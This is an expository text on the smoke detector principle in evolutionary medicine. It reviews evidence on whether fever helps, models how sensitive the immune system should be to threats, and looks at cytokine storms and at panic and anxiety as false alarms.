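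### Experiments that set the temperature directly

Drugs that lower a fever have other effects too, so it is hard to tell from drug studies what the temperature itself does. Lizards become feverish by moving somewhere warm, so an experimenter can allow or prevent a fever without drugs by controlling the temperature of the enclosure. Matthew Kluger did this with infected lizards in the 1970s. *Should we treat fever in critically ill patients?*, a review of fever trials, reports that the lizards he kept at 42°C generally survived, while all those kept at 34°C died. It also describes a similar experiment on mice with peritonitis, an infection of the lining of the abdomen, in which half of the warmer mice survived and none of the cooler ones did.

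The lizard experiment is strong evidence that temperature can decide whether an infected animal lives. It is weaker evidence about people, because the two groups of lizards differed in temperature by 8°C, and a human fever usually raises body temperature by no more than 3°C.

In *Avian-origin influenza A viruses tolerate elevated pyrexic temperatures in mammals*, Turnbull, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a temperature difference closer to that of a human fever. Mice do not develop a typical fever when they catch influenza, so the researchers housed some at 36°C and others at 22°C, with five mice in each group. Early in the infection, the mice housed at 36°C were at least 2°C warmer than the others. All the infected mice at 22°C lost a lot of weight, while those at 36°C stayed at a healthy weight.

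A warm cage might help a sick mouse in many ways, such as by sparing it the effort of keeping warm. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a strain of the virus that tolerates heat. At 22°C, this strain made mice as ill as the ordinary one did. At 36°C, most mice with the heat-tolerant strain lost so much weight that the researchers had to put them down, but none with the ordinary strain did. If the benefit had come from comfort or a stronger immune response, warmth should have protected against both strains. One day after infection, warmth had cut the amount of ordinary virus in the lungs almost tenfold, but the amount of heat-tolerant virus only about twofold.

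This is good evidence that a small rise in temperature can itself protect a mammal against a virus. But a warm cage does not reproduce everything that happens in a fever, and the researchers did not know the exact temperature in the mice's airways. *Avian influenza A virus polymerase gene leads to temperature-resistant genome replication* (Williams, Gygli and colleagues, 2026) also found that some influenza viruses grow well in cell culture at 40°C, where an ordinary human strain barely grew. These viruses did not make mice sicker, but influenza usually makes mice colder, so the experiment could not show whether tolerating heat helps a virus during a fever.

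### Trials in patients

The best-known trial of fever treatment is HEAT, which Paul Young and colleagues published in 2015. It randomly assigned 700 adults in intensive care with a temperature of at least 38°C and a probable infection to paracetamol or a placebo. The review *Therapeutic hyperthermia for the treatment of infection* reports no overall difference in deaths after 28 or 90 days or in time spent in intensive care. Survivors who took paracetamol left intensive care after 3.5 days, compared with 4.3 days for those given the placebo. Patients who died had spent 10.4 days there if they took paracetamol, compared with 4 days if they were given the placebo. The review attributes these differences to doctors judging how ill patients are partly by their temperature.

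HEAT was a weak test of fever's effects, because paracetamol lowered temperatures by only about 0.5°C compared with the placebo. *Acetaminophen and Clinical Outcomes in Sepsis* notes that many patients in both groups also received paracetamol outside the trial treatment, which may have hidden an effect. The same paper suggests that paracetamol may protect critically ill patients from a kind of chemical damage unrelated to fever. If so, the drug could do both good and harm, and the trial would show only the net effect.

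*Fever therapy in febrile adults* (Holgersson, Ceric and colleagues, 2022) combined the 42 available trials, which included 5,140 patients. The trials treated fever with drugs, physical cooling or both. Sixteen trials, with 2,415 patients, recorded deaths. In these trials, 23.0% of patients in the treated groups died, compared with 22.6% in the control groups (risk ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.19). Serious adverse events were also about equally common in both groups.

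That interval includes effects that would matter to patients. Compared with 226 deaths per 1,000 untreated patients, it ranges from 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 43 more. The analysis ruled out that treating fever cuts deaths by 22% or more. But the possibility that treatment increases deaths matters more for the smoke detector principle, and the interval includes increases of up to 19%. A trial would need about 11,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Holgersson and colleagues rated every trial as having at least some risk of bias, and most of the patients in the mortality analysis were critically ill.

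*The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) make only a weak recommendation against treating fever in sepsis. The estimate behind it is 43 more deaths per 1,000 treated patients, but it is uncertain, with a range from 48 fewer deaths to 174 more.

Cooling patients below normal temperature has done harm. *Let fever do its job*, a review that argues against routine treatment of fever, describes two trials of such cooling, one in meningitis and one in septic shock, that ended early because more of the cooled patients were dying. These trials are poor evidence that fever helps, because they made patients abnormally cold rather than returning them to normal temperature. Physical cooling also leaves the setting of the body's thermostat unchanged, so a patient who is not heavily sedated shivers and uses more energy to fight the cooling.

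Studies of milder infections suggest that treating fever slows recovery slightly. *Antipyretic Use in Noncritically Ill Patients With Fever* reports an experiment in which Graham and colleagues exposed 60 healthy volunteers to a common cold virus and gave them aspirin, paracetamol, ibuprofen or a placebo. Those on aspirin or paracetamol produced fewer antibodies and had worse nasal symptoms. They also tended to shed virus for longer, though this difference could have been due to chance. In another study, of volunteers infected with influenza or *Shigella*, those who took fever-reducing drugs were ill for longer. However, the researchers did not assign these drugs at random, and people who feel worse take more of them.

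### What a null result shows

When a trial finds that suppressing fever makes no difference, there could be two explanations. Fever may protect patients, but reducing it with a drug does little harm because it is usually stronger than necessary, or because antibiotics and other defences also protect them. Or fever may no longer do people any good.

The graded model predicts a null result even for a vital defence if the drug weakens it only a little. In Nesse's example, lowering the defence from 4.4 to 3.4 raises the total from 0.44 to 0.46, a change that few trials could detect. Removing the defence altogether raises the total to 10. The curve is almost flat near the best level, so we can learn almost nothing about what would happen without a defence from an experiment that changes it slightly. The half-degree difference in temperature in HEAT may be such a change.

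But if fever is useless, suppressing it should help. The patient would save a good deal of energy and oxygen and lose nothing, which should matter most to someone whose heart or lungs are already struggling. The trials rule out a large benefit from suppressing fever, but not a small one. They are evidence against the extreme views that fever is a heavy burden on the critically ill and that modest treatment of it is deadly, but they don't show whether fever does any good. Selection could preserve fever even if its benefit were small. Saving one more infected animal in a hundred could be enough over many generations, and no fever trial has come close to detecting an effect that small.

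Better evidence would come from trials that compare the effects of suppressing fever to several levels between a high fever and normal temperature. If fever is protective but excessive, patients should do equally well or better as treatment removes the excess, then worse as it removes the part they need. If fever is useless, they should do no worse at any of these levels.

A trial could also compare infections by heat-sensitive microbes with infections by heat-tolerant ones, as Turnbull and colleagues did in mice. If heat itself protects the patient, treating a fever should do more harm in the first group. If fever works by stimulating the immune system, the difference between the groups should be smaller. If fever is useless, treating it should do no harm in either group. Treatment in such a trial should start early, because many patients reach intensive care long after the infection began,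 and in the mice the ordinary virus was much less abundant in the warm group after one day but not after two.

Some observational studies have also compared patients with and without infections. *Warming up for a better fever*, which reports a pilot study of fever in children with cancer, cites a large study of intensive care patients. Among those with an infection, a higher peak temperature on the first day was associated with a lower risk of death. Among those without one, the risk rose as temperatures went above 39°C. *Association of body temperature and antipyretic treatments with mortality* similarly found that fevers of 39.5°C or more were associated with a higher risk of death only in patients without sepsis. This would be expected if fever burdens all patients but benefits only those with an infection. But very sick patients may be unable to produce a fever, in which case a low temperature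 would be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of death. Holgersson and colleagues found no differences between subgroups in the randomised trials, though they note that their tests probably had too little statistical power to detect any.

### Harm to other people

The trials measure only effects on the patient. H in Nesse's rule likewise includes only the harm that a defence prevents to the animal producing it. But someone who takes a drug for fever may shed more virus and feel well enough to go to work, where they could infect others.

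Earn, Andrews and Bolker (2014), in *Population-level effects of suppressing fever*, estimated how much this adds to influenza epidemics. They had to assemble the estimate from separate pieces:

- In an experiment on ferrets, animals with suppressed fevers shed about 1.8 times as much virus as the others.
- Across 30 studies in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers, larger doses of virus infected more people. Combined with the ferret figure and with rates of spread within households, this implies that a person who treats a fever is about 6% more likely to infect a contact.
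- Only about a third of infected people develop a fever, and the researchers assumed that about two thirds of those treat it. Across the whole population, transmission therefore rises by about 1%.

A standard formula, Z = 1 − e^(−RZ), then gives the size of the epidemic. Z is the share of susceptible people who eventually catch the disease, and R is the number of people each case infects at the start. For seasonal influenza, with R at 1.2, Z is 31.4%. Raising R by 1% raises Z to 32.8%, which is about 5% more cases. For pandemic influenza, with R at 1.8, the same change adds only about 1% more cases, because most people would have caught it anyway.

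The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval for seasonal influenza runs from 0.2% to 12.1% more cases, and it assumes that people who take these drugs shed extra virus as ferrets do. Earn and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they left out the longer infectious period and the extra contact with others. The estimate shows that a drug can be safe for the person who takes it and still harm others, but it doesn't help show whether fever is useful to the patient. A patient who feels better and goes out would spread more virus even if fever had no effect on the virus.

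### When it is safe to block a defence

Nesse argues that blocking defences brings a net benefit only if we can anticipate when a normal response is likely to be essential. His two examples of such responses are coughing after surgery and diarrhoea in DuPont and Hornick's *Shigella* patients. In both, the body is known to have something harmful to expel, so we cannot assume, as we usually can, that the response is probably a false alarm.

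A doctor's own experience is a poor guide to rare harms. Nesse points out that even after many safe prescriptions, the next one may cause harm. If suppressing a cough caused pneumonia in one patient in 1,000, a doctor who had suppressed coughs in 500 patients would have a 61% chance of having seen no cases.

Sometimes a doctor can reduce the harm a defence does without weakening the defence. Replacing the fluid and salts lost through diarrhoea protects the patient against dehydration while the gut goes on clearing the infection. In Nesse's example, cutting the harm done by each unit of defence to a quarter doubles the best level of defence, from 4.4 to 8.8. Good supportive care can therefore make it right to tolerate a stronger response.

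In other cases, blocking the defence is clearly right because something other than the usual threat has set it off. Nesse credits Jennifer Weil with the example of heart failure. When the heart pumps too little blood, the change in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid. This helps if the cause is dehydration, by far the most likely cause of low pressure in the ancestral environment. But it makes heart failure worse, so doctors prescribe diuretics to remove the extra fluid.

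Nesse also thinks it is reasonable to treat the fever and discomfort of a cold, because the body has other defences against colds. He warns doctors against withholding relief in the belief that defences are always useful. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against giving drugs solely to lower a feverish child's temperature, which still allows treatment for a child who is in distress.

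For many common illnesses, doctors still lack the trials they would need. In 2005, Nesse reported that blocking fever slightly prolongs chickenpox, but he could not say how it affects influenza or whether sprays that stop a runny nose prolong a cold. He thought the necessary studies would be simple to carry out. Twenty years later, Turnbull and colleagues were still calling for research on whether treating a fever makes seasonal influenza worse.

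## Immune recognition as a trade-off between missed infection and self-damage

An unnecessary fever or bout of vomiting usually wastes only energy or a meal, but an unnecessary immune response can destroy healthy tissue. In type 1 diabetes, for example, immune cells kill the cells that make insulin. Immunologists call damage from the body's own immune response immunopathology. Immunity is therefore a good test of what the smoke detector principle implies when false alarms do serious harm.

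The immune system can't avoid these errors altogether, because parasite molecules overlap with those of the body and its harmless bacteria. In 2017 Metcalf, Tate and Graham modelled the trade-off using signal detection theory. According to *The Evolution and Medicine Review*, they found that the best sensitivity rises with the risk of death from pathogens and falls with the risk of death from immunopathology. Downie, Mayer and colleagues extended the model to infection risks that change with age in *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history and parasite* (2021).

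### The curve and the risks of death

The model links sensitivity to specificity with a simple ROC curve:

sensitivity = 1 − exp(−γ(1 − specificity))

The term 1 − specificity is the false-alarm rate. Like d′ in the bell-curve model, a higher γ (gamma) means that signals from parasites and from harmless sources overlap less. Downie and colleagues mostly set this constant at 4. At that value, an immune system that responds to 10% of harmless signals detects 33% of infections, and one that responds to half of them detects 86%. Oddly, under this formula, an immune system that responded to every harmless signal would still miss 2% of infections.

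Each outcome carries its own risk of death:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| **Response** | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **No response** | 0.3 | 0 |

These figures are hazards, which add together before the model converts them into a chance of survival. On its own, a hazard of 0.3 means a 26% chance of dying, and a hazard of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance. Every animal also has a background hazard of 0.15 from other causes. If i is the infection risk, which is the base rate of the threat, the chance of surviving is:

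exp(−[0.15 + (1 − i) × 0.1 × (1 − specificity) + i × 0.3 × (1 − sensitivity) + i × 0.01 × sensitivity])

In Nesse's outcome table, a hit and a false alarm carry the same loss, D. In this example, a response is ten times as dangerous to a healthy animal as to an infected one, even though the 0.01 for a hit covers both the infection and any immunopathology that comes with it. This assumption is generous about hits, since a response that damages healthy tissue would presumably do some of the same damage during an infection. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in any species.

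### The best threshold at a single age

Suppose first that infection risk is the same throughout life, so that the best immune system is the one that gives the best chance of survival. Its threshold sits where the slope of the ROC curve equals the criterion we derived for the impala. The harm of a false alarm is 0.1, and responding to a real infection saves 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29, so the criterion is:

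(1 − i)/i × 0.1/0.29

The slope of this curve is γ × exp(−γ × false-alarm rate). With an infection risk of 0.6, the criterion is 0.23, and the best false-alarm rate is 71%, where the slope falls to that value. With a risk of 0.2, the criterion is 1.38 and the best false-alarm rate is 27%.

| Infection risk | False-alarm rate | Specificity | Sensitivity | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
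| 0.6 | 71% | 0.29 | 0.94 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 62% |

Where infection is common, the best immune system responds to most harmless signals. Where infection is less common, the best immune system ignores about a third of infections, even though missing an infection is three times as dangerous as a false alarm. A larger share of this second system's alarms are still false, because fewer of the signals come from parasites.

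If a detected infection had the same hazard as a false alarm, 0.1, the best immune response would be even more restrained. The best specificity would rise from 0.29 to 0.38 at the higher infection risk and from 0.73 to 0.83 at the lower one.

The next table keeps the infection risk at 0.2 and the other hazards at their original values, and changes only the harm done by a false alarm.

| Hazard from a false alarm | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
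|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 31% |
| 0.29 or more | 0% | 0% |

The first row shows the smoke detector principle in its usual form. But when a false alarm is two thirds as dangerous as an undetected infection, the best system misses most infections, and at 0.29 it never responds. The principle therefore predicts an immune system that responds readily only where infection is common or dangerous enough to justify the damage.

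The complete shutdown in the last row depends partly on the shape of the curve. With γ at 4, no signal is more than four times as likely to come from a parasite as from a harmless source, so even the strongest signal is weak evidence. On the same curve and with the original hazards, an animal with an infection risk below 8% should also never respond. If signals from parasites and harmless sources followed two equally wide bell curves, the shift towards restraint would remain, but it would not end in a shutdown, because a strong enough signal would always justify a response.

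Metcalf and Koskella (2019), in *Protective microbiomes can limit the evolution of host pathogen defense*, found that selection could also favour an immune system that never responds, for a different reason. Many of the bacteria that live on and in an animal protect it by competing with pathogens, so a false alarm that kills them removes a defence. In their model, never responding is more likely to be an animal's best strategy when its bacteria give good protection and closely resemble the pathogens, and when immune responses do a lot of harm and have little effect on the pathogens. A species that evolved this way would be vulnerable to any new pathogen that its bacteria could not keep out.

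Poorer discrimination can raise or lower the threshold. Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, found that it favours more sensitivity where infection is common and damaging, but more specificity where infection is rare and immunopathology is damaging. The one-age model shows the same pattern in the false-alarm rate. Reducing γ from 4 to 2 raises the best rate from 71% to 100% when the infection risk is 0.6, but lowers it from 27% to 19% when the risk is 0.2. An animal with poor information should fall back on whichever policy would be better with no information.

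### Mild responses and low thresholds

So far, the harm of a false alarm has been held constant. But selection can also change the strength of the response, and a weaker response does less damage when it misfires. Metcalf and Graham let both sensitivity and response strength vary, assuming that a stronger response controls pathogens better but injures the animal more. They found that an animal can do well by detecting most infections and responding mildly, or by detecting few and responding strongly. An animal that combines high sensitivity with strong responses does badly, because it has many false alarms and each does a lot of damage.

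This adds to the argument of Nesse, who treats the harm done by a defence as given. An animal may produce a response often because it does little harm, but that frequent use may also be why the response became mild.

Metcalf and Graham used the two strategies to explain differences between the sexes. In many mammals, females are better at detecting pathogens. Human females get fewer infections of many kinds and respond more strongly to vaccines, but they are much more prone to autoimmune disease. Males tend to have more of the cells that kill infected cells, and they fare worse in septic shock. At first the model predicted the opposite pattern, with males more sensitive than females. It matched the observations only when they added higher risks of infection or death while females are bearing and raising young. The model therefore offers a possible explanation for these sex differences, but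 it did not predict them independently.

### How the age at infection can reverse the result

In Downie and colleagues' model, an animal keeps the same sensitivity and specificity for life. If infection risk changes with age, this setting has to be a compromise, and the best compromise depends on which ages matter most for fitness.

The researchers measured fitness as λ (lambda), the factor by which a population multiplies in each time step in the long run. They calculated λ as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix containing the number of offspring and the chance of survival at each age. They did this for every specificity from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and took the one with the highest λ as the best.

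If infection risk is the same at every age, the same setting is best at every age, regardless of how long the animal lives or when it breeds. If the risk varies with age, the best setting is closer to what suits the ages at which survival most affects λ. In a population that produces many young, these are the early ages.

This can reverse a prediction. Suppose, as a simplified example, that early survival accounts for 80% of the total effect of survival on λ in a fast-breeding species and 40% in a slow-breeding one. In one environment, the infection risk is 0.6 before maturity and 0.2 afterwards; in the other, the two risks are swapped. The total hazard changes in proportion to infection risk, so we can average the two risks, weighted by each age's share of the effect on λ, and then apply the one-age formula.

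| | Infection mostly early | Infection mostly late |
|---|---|---|
| Best specificity, fast breeder | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Best specificity, slow breeder | 0.53 | 0.45 |

The fast breeder should have the less specific immune system where infection is mostly early, because the early risk of 0.6 matters most to it, and the more specific one where infection is mostly late. The two environments differ only in the age at which each risk applies. The risks themselves and the way each species breeds are the same in both.

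Downie and colleagues found the same reversal using 298 matrices for 129 species of chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates. They set the infection risk at 0.45 before maturity and 0.2 after it, or the other way round. A reproductive rate one standard deviation above average was associated with a best specificity 0.042 lower when the risk fell at maturity and 0.041 higher when it rose. The effects of age at first breeding and expected lifespan after maturity also changed direction.

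Some of these results depend on how sharply the risk changes. When the risk changed gradually over life rather than suddenly, age at first breeding no longer had a clear effect, and the effect of lifespan after maturity was reversed. The result for reproductive rate held in both cases.

Differences in when infection strikes may explain why biologists have had trouble finding a consistent link between lifespan and immunity. Some studies find that longer-lived species invest more in immune defence and others do not, but few take account of the timing of infection. The 2017 model predicted that sensitivity should fall as lifespan rises, all else being equal, but later results show that the direction can depend on how risk varies with age.

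The explanation is still untested. The researchers gave every species the same risks of infection, of death from infection and of immunopathology, because nobody knows the real ones. They also left out how immunity affects the spread of disease, although a population that detected infections better would presumably have fewer infections. A proper test would need long-term records of infection at each age and a way to compare immune thresholds across species. Downie and colleagues suggest exposing animals to increasing doses of a foreign molecule and recording the dose at which they respond.

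### Why a second signal helps

An immune system can also improve its discrimination instead of moving its threshold. In the one-age model with an infection risk of 0.2, doubling γ from 4 to 8 raises the share of infections that the best system detects from 66% to 83% and lowers its false-alarm rate from 27% to 22%. The combined hazard from infection and immunopathology falls by about a third.

Requiring two cues whose errors are independent can improve discrimination. A comment on The Evolution and Medicine Review describes an analogy that the immunologist Donald Forsdyke drew in 1968 with the liquid scintillation counter, which detects radioactivity by the faint flashes of light it causes. A photocell sometimes discharges at random, which looks the same as a flash, so the counter has two photocells and records a flash only when both respond at the same moment. A real flash reaches both photocells,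 but their random discharges rarely coincide.

Requiring two cues can reduce false alarms without missing more threats, which a stricter threshold on one cue cannot do. In the bell-curve model, suppose a cue has a d′ of 2 and its threshold is set so that the system catches 84% of real threats, with a false-alarm rate of 16%. If the system also requires a second, independent cue of the same quality, with the same threshold, it catches only 71% of threats. Lowering both thresholds until it again catches 84% gives a false-alarm rate of only 7%. The gain comes from the second cue's extra information, so it would disappear if the same noise affected both cues.

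Many immune cells need a second signal to become active. Bretscher (2022), in *An integrated view of immunological tolerance*, describes a model that he and Melvin Cohn proposed in 1970. In this model, lymphocytes, white blood cells that each carry receptors for a particular target, receive one signal when they bind that target. A lymphocyte that receives only this signal for a few days shuts down. It becomes active only if it also receives a signal from a helper lymphocyte that has recognised the same target.

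This arrangement depends on a difference in timing. The body's own molecules are present from early in life, so each new lymphocyte that could attack them meets its target while it has few or no partners, and shuts down. Lymphocytes that match a foreign molecule can build up for years before that molecule arrives, and by then there are enough of them to activate one another.

The helper cell's signal is useful only if it and the cell it helps respond to the same target. Otherwise, an infection anywhere in the body could allow an attack on healthy tissue. Bretscher's laboratory tested this with two unrelated molecules. Helper cells specific to one could help activate cells specific to the other when the two molecules were joined, but not when they were separate.

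Immunologists disagree about which cue matters most: foreign molecules (the self/non-self theory), tissue damage (the danger theory) or sudden change (the discontinuity theory). In *Biological and clinical implications of a model of surveillance immunity*, Willmann and Moita propose that the body combines two cues. Receptors for microbial molecules can't distinguish a pathogen from a harmless bacterium, because both carry the same molecules, but a pathogen also disrupts the body's normal functions. They predict that cells contain "molecular coincidence detectors", which respond fully only when both kinds of evidence are present. They suggest that inflammasomes, clusters of proteins that trigger inflammation, may be one example, and that others remain to be discovered.

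### T cells that respond only in numbers

T cells are lymphocytes that recognise peptides, short fragments of protein that other cells display on their surface. The body builds T-cell receptors at random, so some bind the body's own peptides. The thymus, the organ in which T cells mature, destroys many of the cells that carry such receptors before they can enter the blood.

This screening is incomplete. Mora and Walczak (2023), in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance*, report that a T cell is screened for only four or five days. By one estimate, it encounters about 7,000 of the body's own peptides in that time, or 2% to 10% of the total. Levine (2014) roughly calculates the chance of avoiding autoimmunity if any one of the T cells that screening misses could start an attack. With about a million different receptors in circulation, that chance would be around 1 in 10,000.

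Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty (2013), in *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself*, proposed that an immune response depends on how many T cells respond to the same peptide. The thymus removes some of the T cells that bind the body's own peptides, so fewer should respond to one of these than to a foreign peptide. According to Mora and Walczak, the model's best quorum is about 40 cells. One of the body's own peptides would activate 10 to 30 cells, and a foreign one 50 to 100.

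Mora and Walczak compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result from the theory of voting. If each of 101 jurors independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A single T cell's response is similarly poor evidence. If a foreign peptide activates 75 cells on average and one of the body's own activates 20, a given cell is less than four times as likely to respond to the foreign peptide. The number of responding cells, however, is very good evidence. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) treats this number as following a bell curve whose variance equals its average, so the standard deviations are about 9 cells for the foreign peptide and 4.5 for the body's own. A quorum of 40 is then at least four standard deviations from either average, and missing the foreign peptide or reacting to the body's own would each happen less than once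 in 10,000 cases.

The size of the quorum is only a threshold. What improves discrimination is that the count combines evidence from many cells.

T cells can detect one another's activity through interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein. Levine explains that activated T cells release IL-2, which stimulates others to act once it reaches a certain concentration. MIT's *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)* adds that regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses, consume IL-2 without making any, so they can stop a few self-reactive cells from starting an attack. It also cites a 2018 experiment by Polonsky and colleagues, in which T cells clustered around a cell displaying their target and multiplied only above a certain density. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* cites experimental evidence for a minimum quorum of 30 activated cells, close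 to the model's 40.

These experiments are good evidence that T cells act collectively, but they don't show that counting is enough to prevent autoimmunity. Even before the thymus removes any T cells, the number that match a peptide varies by a factor of ten or even a hundred between peptides. Mora and Walczak give the example of one of the body's own peptides that starts with 200 matching cells and loses half of them. A foreign peptide that started with 100 and lost none would have the same number left, so no quorum could separate the two.

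The estimates are also hard to reconcile. To reduce the count from 75 to 20, the thymus would have to remove almost three quarters of the cells that match a peptide. But if each cell meets a random 2–10% of the body's peptides, the thymus would remove only 2–10% of the matching cells, and the two counts would overlap heavily. The quorum would work better for peptides that maturing cells meet more often than average, but the body would need some other safeguard for the rest.

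Regulatory T cells may help restrain immune attacks on the body's own tissue. They tend to bind the body's own peptides more strongly than other T cells do, so they gather where restraint is most needed. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations by Regulatory T Cell* describes a model in which they make it possible to tell the body's own peptides from foreign ones even when T cells bind both with similar strength. Mora and Walczak caution that regulatory cells make up only about 5–10% of the group of T cells they belong to, and that nobody has established whether so few could do this alone.

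### Is severe inflammation a false alarm?

In some severe infections, the immune response seems to do more harm than the microbe. Doctors call the most extreme cases cytokine storms, after the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Nesse and Jay Schulkin have applied the smoke detector principle to inflammation. In a passage quoted in *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19*, they argue that inflammation does little harm compared with the catastrophe that could follow if the response is too weak.

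Joe Alcock and Alix Masters, who wrote that 2021 review, accept this argument as a possible explanation for some excessive responses. They point to a receptor called TLR4, which detects lipopolysaccharide, a molecule in the outer coat of many bacteria. Lipopolysaccharide can cause life-threatening sepsis even without live bacteria, which is a false alarm. Yet blocking the receptor's response during real infections has not improved survival, and has sometimes reduced it. This suggests that the response is useful on average, even though it can be fatal.

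The argument works better for ordinary inflammation than for a cytokine storm. A swollen finger does little harm, so it makes sense for the body to inflame a cut that may not be infected. But a response that can kill the patient is not a low-risk precaution. In most patients with sepsis the infection is real, so the question is whether the response is too strong. As we saw with graded defences, the best response is weaker when the worst outcomes come from responding too strongly.

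Alcock and Masters describe another account, immune brinksmanship, which doesn't depend on uncertainty about the threat. The body harms itself because the response harms the pathogen more. They compare it to a country that cuts off trade with a rival, expecting the rival to suffer more. Selection can favour this risky strategy if it usually works, even though some patients die when it fails. A death from inflammation would then mean that a risky response to a real threat had failed, whereas on the smoke detector account the response was unnecessary or stronger than it needed to be.

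The two accounts differ on what should happen when a drug weakens the immune response. If the response is excessive, a moderate reduction should help the patient, or at least do no harm. If the response is a gamble that is hurting the pathogen, the same reduction may help the pathogen more than the patient.

The drug trials offer some support for brinksmanship. In 1992, researchers reported that patients with severe sepsis were more likely to die if they had high levels of the cytokine interleukin-6 (IL-6). This encouraged attempts to lower cytokine levels. But in a 1996 trial, patients given a drug that blocks another cytokine, tumour necrosis factor (TNF), died more often than those given a placebo. High cytokine levels may have been a sign of severe infection rather than the cause of death. TNF blockers later proved useful against rheumatoid arthritis and other chronic inflammatory diseases,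 but they increase these patients' risk of serious infection.

Most of the other sepsis trials found no benefit, which is weaker evidence. A drug may fail because the inflammation was protecting the patient, but also because doctors gave it too late or because it blocked one cytokine while others kept driving the response.

COVID-19 produced clearer evidence that inflammation can be excessive. In the RECOVERY trial, the corticosteroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. It did not help patients with milder disease and may have harmed them. When Alcock and Masters wrote in early 2021, none of five randomised trials of tocilizumab, a drug that blocks IL-6, had found fewer deaths after a month. Larger trials published later that year, including one within RECOVERY, found a modest reduction in deaths among severely ill patients. The inflammatory response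 therefore seems to do more harm than good in some patients with severe COVID-19, though these trials do not show whether it was excessive from the start or became so as the disease progressed.

Alcock and Masters also suggest that some extreme responses occur because the body meets a situation it did not evolve to handle. For example, humans have had little time to adapt to a virus that probably came from bats. A clearer case is the Jarisch–Herxheimer reaction, in which patients treated for syphilis or Lyme disease can develop fever and low blood pressure, and sometimes die. The bacteria normally hide many of their molecules from the immune system, but an antibiotic kills so many bacteria at once that these molecules flood the body. The immune system then responds as it would to a sudden massive infection, even though the drug is clearing the bacteria.

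## Panic and anxiety as normal false alarms

A panic attack is a sudden rush of terror, with a pounding heart, fast breathing, sweating and often a sense of imminent death. The physiologist Walter Cannon described nearly the same bodily changes in animals preparing to fight or flee. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, explain how each change helps an animal under attack. Adrenaline makes the liver release glucose and the blood clot more readily. Blood moves from the skin and gut to the muscles. Fast breathing brings in oxygen, and sweat cools the body and makes it slippery. The sense of doom also helps, because it stops the animal from delaying.

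In *An evolutionary perspective on panic disorder and agoraphobia* (1987), Nesse argued that panic is not pathological in itself. People with panic disorder have repeated attacks in which they panic in the normal way, but when there is no real danger. On this view, a person having a panic attack in a supermarket is responding as an impala does when it flees a lion, but with no predator present. The symptoms closely match the needs of a fleeing animal, which is good evidence that panic evolved as an escape response, but this doesn't show how often panic should occur.

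Anxiety is milder than panic and usually comes first. Marks and Nesse compare the two to nausea and vomiting. Nausea stops an animal from eating more of a suspect food, and extreme nausea ends in vomiting. Similarly, anxiety makes an animal stop, look for the source of a possible threat and plan what to do. Sudden or extreme danger turns anxiety into panic. Anxious people also notice threats sooner and tend to read ambiguous information as threatening, so a smaller cue should be enough to make them panic.

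A false alarm can begin before the brain has finished identifying what it sees. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of False Alarm in Response to Fear Stimulus*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 students looking at pictures of real snakes, toy snakes and household objects. The responses to real and toy snakes differed detectably only after about 300 milliseconds. This could explain why someone jumps at a toy snake and then relaxes. But the study was small and did not measure fear during the task, so it is only indirect evidence about what triggers an alarm.

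Other animals also flee from harmless things. Nesse notes that birds leave a garden feeder whenever a shadow passes overhead. Yet prey animals do not run from every sign of a predator. Marks and Nesse note that animals on the African plains are less afraid of a predator's presence than of its approach or signs that it is hunting. To find an animal's threshold for fleeing, researchers would have to vary the strength of a cue and record when the animal flees. In 2005, Nesse knew of many observations of alarm calls in birds and prairie dogs, but of no experiments that did this systematically.

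### When a low threshold makes sense

*Anxiety* (Bateson, Brilot and Nettle, 2011) uses signal detection theory to predict who should be anxious. Its formula for the best threshold is a simplified version of the impala's criterion. The formula implies that people should become anxious more readily where danger is common, and also if they would cope badly with danger, because a miss would then harm them more.

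Some animal evidence fits both predictions. Belding's ground squirrels from populations that face more predators show stronger anxiety-like responses, and stress hormones differ between populations within weeks of the pups leaving the nest. Animals far from cover or at the edge of a group are more vigilant, as are pregnant and nursing females. Reef fish with access to a cleaner wrasse, which removes their parasites, have weaker stress responses, perhaps because healthier fish cope better with danger.

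In humans, Bateson and colleagues point to higher anxiety among people who are poor, live alone, suffer domestic violence or have lost mobility through injury or illness. The theory accounts for these patterns, but they are weak evidence for it because most theories of anxiety would predict that hardship makes people anxious. Someone who faces more threats will also have more alarms, even if their threshold never changes. A more distinctive prediction is that treating chronic pain should reduce anxiety, because a person in less pain is less vulnerable.

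One of their predictions is partly wrong. They write that the ratio of false alarms to hits should rise with both the probability of a threat and vulnerability. In the bell-curve model, the ratio rises with vulnerability but falls as threats become more common, as we saw with the impala. In a dangerous place, the impala runs from more harmless noises, but the number of real lions grows faster.

Bateson and colleagues interpret generalised anxiety disorder, which involves at least six months of excessive worry, as a low threshold for anxiety. They suggest that "excessive" could mean that an unusually high proportion of a person's alarms are false. By that measure, if two people had equally well-set thresholds, the one in the safer neighbourhood could look more disordered.

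### Is too little fear dangerous?

If frequent false alarms are worthwhile, people and animals with too few of them should come to harm. Psychiatrists are unlikely to notice this, because people rarely seek treatment for a lack of fear. Marks and Nesse call this "hypophobia" and point to species on remote islands that lost their fear of predators. Many of these species died out soon after humans arrived and brought predators.

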